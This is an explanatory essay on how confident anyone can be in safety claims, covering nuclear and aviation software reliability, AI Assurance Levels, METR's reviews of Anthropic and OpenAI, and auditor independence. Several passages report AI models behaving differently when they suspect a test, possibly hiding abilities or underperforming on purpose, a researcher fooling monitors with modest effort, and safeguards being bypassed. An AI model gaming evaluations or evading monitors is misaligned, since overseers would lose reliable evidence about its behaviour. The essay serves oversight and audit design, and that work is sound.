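Some systems must fail far less often than 1 in 10,000 times. A common target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

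Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer can conclude from a long period without failures. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will last at least another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. Even odds of a billion more hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can start from a more favourable view, but the result then depends largely on that initial view. For example, someone who wants even odds of a million hours but tests for only a thousand must more or less believe before testing that the system will last a million.

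In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait for a failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the rarest faults take longest to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last fault they needed to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

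These results limit what anyone can know about software before it goes into service, but the software may still be excellent. Littlewood cites an estimate of about one software-related accident per ten million hours for each aircraft system. Nobody could have shown this rate by testing when regulators approved the aircraft.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have long used safety levels defined by numbers. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts the safety functions of computer-based systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a system acts only when something goes wrong, as an emergency shutdown system does, its level depends on the average chance that it fails when needed.

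| Level | Chance of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* (2007) that even such a precise level is incomplete unless the assessor also states how likely it is to be right. The standard required at least 70 per cent confidence in failure data for hardware, but its part on software did not mention confidence. The omission matters because people who rely on a system bear the risk that the assessor is wrong.

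Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, which would put it in SIL 3. If the assessor is wrong, the system may fail as often as once in 10. The chance that it fails the next time someone needs it could then be as high as

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109

The total probability of failure is slightly worse than 1 in 100, so the SIL 3 claim supports only SIL 1. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the 10 per cent doubt. A better system would barely help. If the assessor were 90 per cent confident of 1 in 10,000, the total would still be just over 1 in 100. But raising confidence in the original claim from 90 to 99 per cent would reduce the total to about 1 in 500, which is within SIL 2.

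This example assumes that the true failure rate is at most 100 times worse than the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such a limit as a possibility but think it would be hard to defend. Without it, the system might fail every time if the assessor is wrong, and the total would rise to 0.1009, too high even for SIL 1. In that worst case, an assessor who wants to treat a system as no worse than 1 in 1,000 would have to be 99.91 per cent confident that it is better than 1 in 10,000, and few experts would claim to be that sure.

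Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function based on a nuclear case study. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it belonged in SIL 2 or better, but their average estimate of the failure rate was 0.01, on the border with SIL 1. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, for example, lowering a claim by two levels if it depends mainly on expert judgement and on evidence that the developer followed the right procedures.

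The ratings AI developers publish depend heavily on both. A rating of "very low" also doesn't correspond to a stated failure rate, so readers can't calculate how much the developer's own doubt adds to the risk.

### Claim limits

Some regulators cap the reliability anyone may claim for a system, however good the evidence looks. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets this claim limit at 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. A draft British guide from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, gave the same figure. ONR allows for a stronger claim if software engineering improves enough to justify one.

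Other countries take a similar position. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), regulators and technical bodies from nine countries agree to treat any claim better than 1 in 10,000 with "extreme caution". They say their positions also apply to any machine learning proposed for a nuclear plant.

Developers can claim the maximum level only if they can justify it. ONR expects inspectors to allow a claim of no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands unless the plant's operator can justify more. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands by testing, the operator needs about 46,000 tests without a failure, which gives 99 per cent confidence. ONR accepts about 7,000 for a best estimate at 50 per cent confidence, which operators may use when they model the risk of the whole plant. A claim of "1 in 10,000"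 can therefore have either level of confidence, and ONR labels the stronger kind "high confidence".

If a plant can't justify a stronger reliability claim for one system, it needs a second system. The two protection systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, were allowed to fail together at most once in 10 million demands. Littlewood recounts that the operator wanted to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands for the computer-based system and 1 in 1,000 for a separate hardwired one. Regulators were not confident enough in the software and would accept only 1 in 1,000 for the computer-based system. They licensed the station after assessors judged the hardwired system to be ten times more reliable than they had first thought.

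Multiplying the two figures assumes that the systems fail independently. Independence is more plausible for a computer and a hardwired circuit than for two computer programs, because an input that defeats one program is probably difficult and may well defeat the other. The task force therefore doesn't let operators claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands by combining four systems that each fail once in 10.

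AI developers also combine safeguards. If a model's refusals, a filter and a monitor each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, only 1 in 1,000 would get through. But a request disguised as a chemistry lesson might get past all three. An AI regulator could borrow the idea of a claim limit for such cases, or rule that a developer can't claim "very low" risk based on a staff survey.

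A claim limit will sometimes deny an excellent system the credit it deserves. Sizewell B was very expensive to license, and by 2007 nobody had reported a software failure there. However, the regulators couldn't have known that in advance, and the limit meant the station had to have a good second system in case the software failed.

### What carries over to AI

Unlike aircraft testers, AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they may be able to complete 30,000 trials in an afternoon. Meeting the assumptions behind the rule of three is much harder. ONR expects tests to be independent of one another and to match the situations the system will meet in use, in the same proportions. The tested system also has to be set up as it will be in service, and the testers need a reliable way to recognise a failure.

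A more basic problem with tests for dangerous abilities is that repeated failures can't prove a model lacks an ability, although one success would show that it has it. If a model fails 300 times to break into a computer, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its success rate with those prompts and tools. That bound does not apply to someone with better tools, who might succeed at once. The cybersecurity scores that rose from 5 to 100 per cent on retesting suggest this can happen.

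Even a correct limit may be less reassuring than it looks. If a model gives help 1 per cent of the time, someone who tries 100 times will probably get it at least once.

Trials are also usually not independent. Testers often write a few dangerous requests and then produce variations of each. Suppose their 300 requests are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the outcome. They have in effect run 30 trials, and can claim a failure rate below about 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. The rule also applies only if testers report everything, so a developer that ran five versions of a test and reported only the best could not rely on it.

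People who want to misuse a model search for inputs that its safeguards mishandle and can share what they find, whereas a nuclear plant doesn't search for combinations of temperature and pressure that its shutdown system mishandles. A filter might stop 99.99 per cent of ordinary dangerous requests and still fail almost every time against someone who knows a way around it. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute could get round the safeguards of every system it tested. Between model generations, the time its testers needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours. The effort needed to break a safeguard against deliberate misuse is probably more informative than its average failure rate.

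Saturated tests, like the ones that led Anthropic to rely on a staff survey, add little evidence however often testers run them. Safeguard tests have the same weakness if the requests are so crude that any model would refuse them.

A very long clean record can be a reason for suspicion. In one of Littlewood's examples, more than 17,000 tests without a failure lowered an assessor's confidence in a system from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent. The assessor initially had some doubt that the testing procedure could recognise failures, and the results made it seem more likely that the procedure was faulty. Similarly, Anthropic's contractor platforms gave no filter warnings for eleven months because the filters and their logging were off.

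### Models that suspect a test

Some AI models can often tell when they are being tested, a problem aircraft software doesn't have. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way without it. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvalDetectBench* that models behaving differently in tests would undermine the results that developers' safety frameworks depend on. There is some evidence that models do behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which a model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed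 its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning.

More trials don't solve this problem. They reduce random error, but 30,000 trials of a model that suspects a test only measure more precisely how it behaves when it suspects a test. As a rough illustration, if we have 300 clean trials and discard the 96 per cent in which the model thought it might be in an evaluation, the twelve that remain can rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent. This is the harshest way to treat the results, because many of the discarded trials may have been good evidence, but nobody can say how many without knowing how suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

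### What a safety case can add

A developer could reply that it never meant to rely on tests alone. Nuclear operators don't either; they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ONR expects this argument to have two parts. The operator has to show that the software's makers followed good engineering practice throughout, and an independent team has to examine the finished product. The team may read the source code and find a fault that thousands of tests would have missed.

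A safety case can also help address the weaknesses of AI tests. For example, a developer worried that its model is hiding an ability could train a copy to perform as well as possible on the dangerous task. If the copy still fails, the original is less likely to have been hiding the ability. The developer could then argue separately that its safeguards would contain the harm even if the model had the ability.

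Each step in an argument adds doubt. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident in each, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Having two arguments that each support the conclusion separately can reduce the doubt. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent if they are independent, but it could be as high as 10 per cent if they depend on the same assumption. Littlewood and colleagues modelled a case with one argument from testing and another from mathematical verification, and were surprised to find that adding a second sound argument sometimes did not raise confidence.

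A good track record adds only modest support for a stated level. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded every time in n projects. An assessor who started with no opinion of the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe models, the probability that the eleventh is safe is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, assuming it resembles the first ten. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a record like this with a long run of tests without failure would raise confidence, but not dramatically.

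Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's (2024) approach to building justified confidence, to examine an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed from older safety engineering.

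Many of the claims in Anthropic's August argument about misalignment depend on the assumption that its models can't scheme without leaving traces. Another argument based on monitoring would add little, because it would depend on the same assumption. Showing that a model has no access to the systems it would need to cause harm would add more, because that would be true even if the model were hiding something. But a developer can be wrong about access too, as Anthropic was when its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation.

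## How AI assessors state their confidence

Most people who assess AI developers describe the conditions they worked under instead of putting a number on their confidence. They report details such as how long they had, what they could see and who could change their text. Readers can use these details to work out roughly what the assessment might have missed.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed turning such conditions into a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, an auditor spends more time examining the company, has access to more of it, and accepts less without checking.

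### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Several versions of one system, which the auditor can question but not open up, with filters on or off; written statements and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
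| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The inner workings of every model, the training data, and any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
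| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware, through tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The two later dates, like the rest of the last column, are forecasts from January 2026. They assume that someone starts investing heavily soon.

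At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities and makes some attempts to bypass the safeguards, but accepts most of what the company says without checking it. This is enough to catch abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor could easily miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, models the company didn't mention, staff who ignore the written policy, and anything the company hid. In the paper's example, an auditor reports that in three weeks of testing it "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

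An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns some of the company's internal tests, looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It also reads the records of release decisions and asks staff whether they match what happens in practice. This could expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, such as reporting only the best of five versions of a test. In the example conclusion, the auditor has "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. But the auditor examines only samples and assumes that they are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

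At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company has to pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The auditor relies heavily on compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the figures. The auditor could then claim "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments" and rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. The audit would detect most concealment, though perhaps not a scheme that corrupted the monitoring equipment or involved several parties. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

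AAL-4 is designed with a sceptic in mind. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and it could be used to verify that the United States and China are both keeping to shared AI safety standards. In the example conclusion, logs and hardware checks confirm that a company has kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". A completely new method of evasion might still work, as might an attack on an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the logs.

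Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest one way to identify these companies is to check whether they produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art.

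### Confident audits of unsafe companies

The levels grade the audit, not the company. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. But all four example conclusions are favourable. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies cooperate with audits and may fix problems before the auditor publishes. If that happens often, most published audits will be favourable whatever their level, and readers who rarely see an unfavourable one may start to mistake the level for a rating of the company.

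The level makes the most difference when an auditor finds nothing wrong. Suppose one company in five has a serious hidden problem, and an audit has a chance d of finding it. Sound companies always pass. The chance that a company with a clean audit has the problem anyway is

0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

If an AAL-1 audit finds 30 per cent of such problems, a clean result lowers the chance that one exists from 20 to about 15 per cent. If an AAL-3 audit finds 90 per cent of them, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. These detection rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. For a problem that the company is deliberately hiding, the detection rate at AAL-1 is close to zero, so a clean result barely changes the chance that the problem exists.

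The strength of a finding of danger depends much less on the assurance level than the strength of a finding of safety does, since a working cyberattack is just as convincing after one week of access as after three years. A single AAL-1 audit can therefore contain a firm finding of danger and a weak finding of safety, both labelled "limited assurance".

The example conclusions also differ in subject. The AAL-1 example is about what a model can do, while the other three are about whether the company ran its tests as described, disclosed its training runs and kept to an agreement. A company could honestly satisfy the auditor on all three and still not know whether its model is safe. Brundage and colleagues make this point about AAL-3, where the remaining doubts include weaknesses in alignment techniques that nobody in the industry has discovered yet.

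### Terms at the head of a report

METR opens many of its reports with a short statement of the terms it worked under, which may cover what it had access to, whether anyone paid it, who could edit the text and what the company removed. It doesn't put a numbered assurance level at the top of its reports.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers knew what the public would not see. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 edition, the reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, but said they had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens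 by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions.

The terms can vary widely even for the same assessor and company, as three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic from autumn 2026 show.

| | September: test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | October: review of the misalignment rating | November: assessment of how far AI speeds up research |
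|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, plus a few tests by METR | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, plus about fifteen interviews |
| Access | 10 working days with the model | One document | Eleven weeks at the company |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Review and edit | Veto and redact | Redact non-public information |
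| What Anthropic removed | Not stated | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Readers can't tell whether METR or Anthropic added a given hedge.

The October review had the narrowest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic engaged them before it announced better terms for outside evaluators, and that they expect future work to follow different terms.

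For the November assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Because they could compare what Anthropic wrote with its internal data, they could form their own estimate of the quantity in dispute, which the October reviewers could not do.

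Deeper access gives an assessor better grounds for a conclusion, but the public may see a smaller share of them. The October review has no redactions because its reviewers saw little confidential material beyond the report under review. METR saw much more for the November assessment, and most of its best evidence was redacted as a result. Ranking these reports by how little they redact would therefore put them in the wrong order.

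METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Without that right, readers could not have distinguished a report with nothing removed from one with redactions that METR was not allowed to mention. METR also printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence would have alarmed or reassured them.

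METR was not paid for the September and November work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models), which METR used in November mostly to analyse data. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it does use significant amounts of free tokens, and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

### How far the levels have got

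The September test looks like AAL-1 as the AAL paper defines it. The test was short, METR could query the model but not inspect its internals, and much of the evidence was Anthropic's own statements. The October review doesn't fit the scale. The reviewers read an internal risk report, a type of document the paper reserves for AAL-2, but did none of the testing that even AAL-1 requires. The scale assumes that time, access and methods increase together, but in practice they often don't.

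The November assessment comes close to AAL-2 in depth. METR had months to work, with internal records, interviews and a private version of the risk report. But it investigated only the pace of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's safety and security practices. METR has examined some of those practices separately, such as when it looked for ways around Anthropic's monitoring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which a model would have had to write out in its reasoning. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

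Together, these pieces cover much of what an AAL-2 auditor would do. But they appeared as separate reports on separate terms, and an AAL-2 audit requires a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole. The forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 therefore looks about right for the depth of access but too optimistic for the breadth.

External evaluators' access is still widening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still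 require that certain sensitive findings be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement would amount to AAL-3 only if METR could examine any system or decision it chose, for years, and someone oversaw METR's own work.

### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

Even a tester with good access has to take some facts about a model on trust. For example, testers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is underperforming on purpose. That only works if the reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answer. It may not if the developer's training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, and outsiders can't tell from the model's answers how the developer trained it.

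When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an "assurance checklist" to ask OpenAI for assurances about the model and its training. METR's conclusions depended partly on the answers. A checklist like this separates what the assessor tested from what the company told it, though it doesn't guarantee that the company's answers are true. If an answer later turns out to be wrong, readers know which conclusions to reconsider.

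The published report left out some details of the checklist and its specific wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed these among the redactions and said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's reasoning, but the exact wording of an assurance can matter, because "we did not train the model on its reasoning" is stronger than "we are not aware of having done so".

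A company can also sincerely give a wrong assurance. If METR had asked Anthropic about the leaks of its models' reasoning before the company discovered the additional leaks, Anthropic would presumably have given a confident but mistaken answer. An AAL-2 auditor with samples of the training logs might have noticed them.

### Grades from public material

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, works with much less access. Its AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) gives companies letter grades based mostly on public material and surveys of the companies.

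This approach has an advantage over METR's, which requires a company to grant access. The institute can grade a company that refuses every auditor and compare it with its rivals on broadly the same kind of evidence. But a grader who sees only public material will find it hard to distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that publishes little about good ones. Survey answers help, but they are company statements of the kind an AAL-1 auditor takes on trust, and that auditor also tests the model.

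Unlike an AAL, a letter grade doesn't show how closely the graders examined a company. A company could get the same C from graders who had read its website or from auditors who had spent a year in its offices. Readers of the index therefore need to look up its methods before deciding how much the difference between a C and a C+ means.

Brundage and colleagues consider public information insufficient for strong assurance, but they still want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that examine companies' public claims. These watchdogs would check whether a claim includes enough detail for someone with similar access to reproduce the result. They would also test whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The same test would suit a panel of graders, because an average of C could come from unanimous Cs or from an even split between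 As and Fs.

### Standards for reporting an evaluation

METR decides what to put at the start of its reports, and another assessor could leave out the awkward parts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI assessors, has tried to set minimum requirements with its first standard, AEF-1. Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, how the company limited their access and what it stopped them from publishing. They also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their payment may not depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their methods.

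A very shallow evaluation could meet AEF-1, as long as the evaluator was open about how shallow it was. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard". Brundage co-founded AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a think tank, and some of its staff helped write AEF-1. A gold standard would have to settle practical questions, such as when companies should let auditors see information about training and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

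STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer's report should disclose about each test of dangerous chemical or biological abilities, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability and how well people do on the same tasks. A reader needs the information covered by AEF-1 to judge the assessor's position and the information covered by STREAM to judge the test, because a report could do well on one standard and badly on the other.

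### Objections to the levels

Companies may quote a numbered assurance level as a mark of safety. "Audited at AAL-3, high assurance" sounds like praise for the company, even if the auditor found that its models were easy to steal. The abbreviation could also cause confusion, because AAL-3 differs by one letter from ASL-3, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that "AAL" already had another meaning in computer security.

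Under this proposal, auditors would state the level in a report together with the scope, conclusions, reservations and reasoning. If the company publishes its own summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. That would work for people who read the summary, but it would do little about sales presentations or headlines, where the level is likely to appear without that context. An oversight body would probably have to police those.

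A second objection is that AAL-1 hardly counts as an audit. The auditor relies heavily on the company's formal statements, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. METR has been more careful with the word. After people became confused about its role, it explained in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything".

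One defense of calling AAL-1 assessments "audits" is that they still provide meaningful evidence compared with a company's assessment of itself, and that the field has to start somewhere. This is a good argument for doing the assessments but a weaker one for calling them audits. Customers know the word from company accounts, where they expect someone to have checked the books, and many will not look up what "limited" assurance means. "Evaluation" would describe most AAL-1 work just as well without implying as much scrutiny.

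The top half of the scale describes audits that nobody can yet carry out. Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 to be very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is completeness, because an auditor would need to know that nothing important was missing, and a single employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They include the upper levels partly to direct research, and they recommend funding for the missing tools and early pilots of both levels. The upper levels are also useful now, because if the scale stopped at AAL-2, the best available audit would have the top grade and readers might assume that it could detect a company that was lying.

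Brundage and colleagues call the assurance levels preliminary sketches and want an oversight body to specify them more rigorously. Until that happens, two competent auditors could assign different levels to the same assessment. One might rate METR's November assessment AAL-2 because of its depth, while another might refuse because it covered only one question. A company that could choose between those auditors could get a higher level by picking the more lenient one.

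Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for auditors to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would therefore have outside investigators spend less effort on checking companies' arguments and more on producing new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible so that outside scientists could judge the work for themselves. If evaluators announced only a verdict, nobody could easily tell a rigorous evaluator from one who was too friendly with the company.

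Brundage and colleagues agree that scrutiny needs evidence, but argue that publication alone can't provide enough, since many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The November assessment partly supports both sides. METR could reach its conclusions only by seeing material that Anthropic would not release, so a strict rule of publishing everything would probably have prevented the work. But because most of the best evidence is missing, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on questions that METR itself found uncertain. With an AAL number, they would have known how closely METR looked, but they would still have had no help in deciding whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly.

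## Whether an outside assessor makes a level trustworthy

Anyone who can't see METR's evidence has to decide how far to trust METR. A certified level needs an independent assessor who has examined the evidence, so a third party's check isn't enough by itself. The third party may depend on the developer for its fees or for permission to come back next year, and it may not have examined the evidence.

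### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence about auditors' independence comes from factories in India. According to UChicago Urban Labs, the state of Gujarat introduced the country's first third-party environmental audits in 1996. Factories chose and paid private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and filed reports with the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many breaches could expect to lose clients. The reports proved unreliable, and in 2009 the regulator asked researchers to help reform the system.

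Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the resulting experiment, which ran for two years. It covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The researchers randomly put 233 plants into a new audit system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

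- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies took fresh readings at a random sample of plants, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because it had become harder to get a passing report without doing so.

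An 80 per cent fall in false passes makes a pass much stronger evidence that a plant complies. Suppose, using invented starting numbers, that 50 of 100 plants comply and that auditors pass all 50, along with 30 that don't. A plant with a pass then has a 50/80, or 63 per cent, chance of complying. If false passes fall from 30 to 6, that chance rises to 50/56, or 89 per cent. Third parties would issue the passes in both cases, and a reader could not tell from the reports which case applied.

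The old auditors were separate companies measuring a physical quantity against a published limit, and many of them still reported false results. Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the improvement. The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor can provide very little assurance when the firm chooses and pays it. A threat of lawsuits or inspections may still keep some of these auditors honest. The new system introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the whole 80 per cent can't be credited to any one of them. Copying only the central fund might have a much smaller effect.

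The blogger gulzar05 (2017) was sceptical of the acclaim for the experiment and pointed out that the researchers had raised the money in the central pool themselves. A regulator that wants to keep such a system going has to find the money elsewhere. Gujarat did adopt part of the reform when its regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

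Applying the result to AI takes some care, because an agency can check a chimney reading with a second probe, but no instrument measures the risk from automated research. An assessor who wants to please an AI developer has less need to lie, because the evidence often leaves room for a generous judgement. That makes the conflict of interest harder to detect, though not necessarily smaller. The telltale cluster of readings just below the limit was also visible only because there were hundreds of plants. A single estimate just under a threshold, such as Anthropic's estimate of its research pace, could easily be honest.

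Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness. The banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to a more generous one. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of this could happen even with honest raters, because a bank that gets two honest ratings and uses the better one will overstate quality on average, just like a developer that reports the better of two test results.

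The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's staff did much of the work behind the certificate. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the aircraft on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down repeatedly. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. Passengers saw the FAA's name on the certificate but could not tell how much of the checking was first-party.

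### Six auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising that their companies would hire outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking that companies should set up under the accord. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned. An internal team checks those controls, and an independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

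The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

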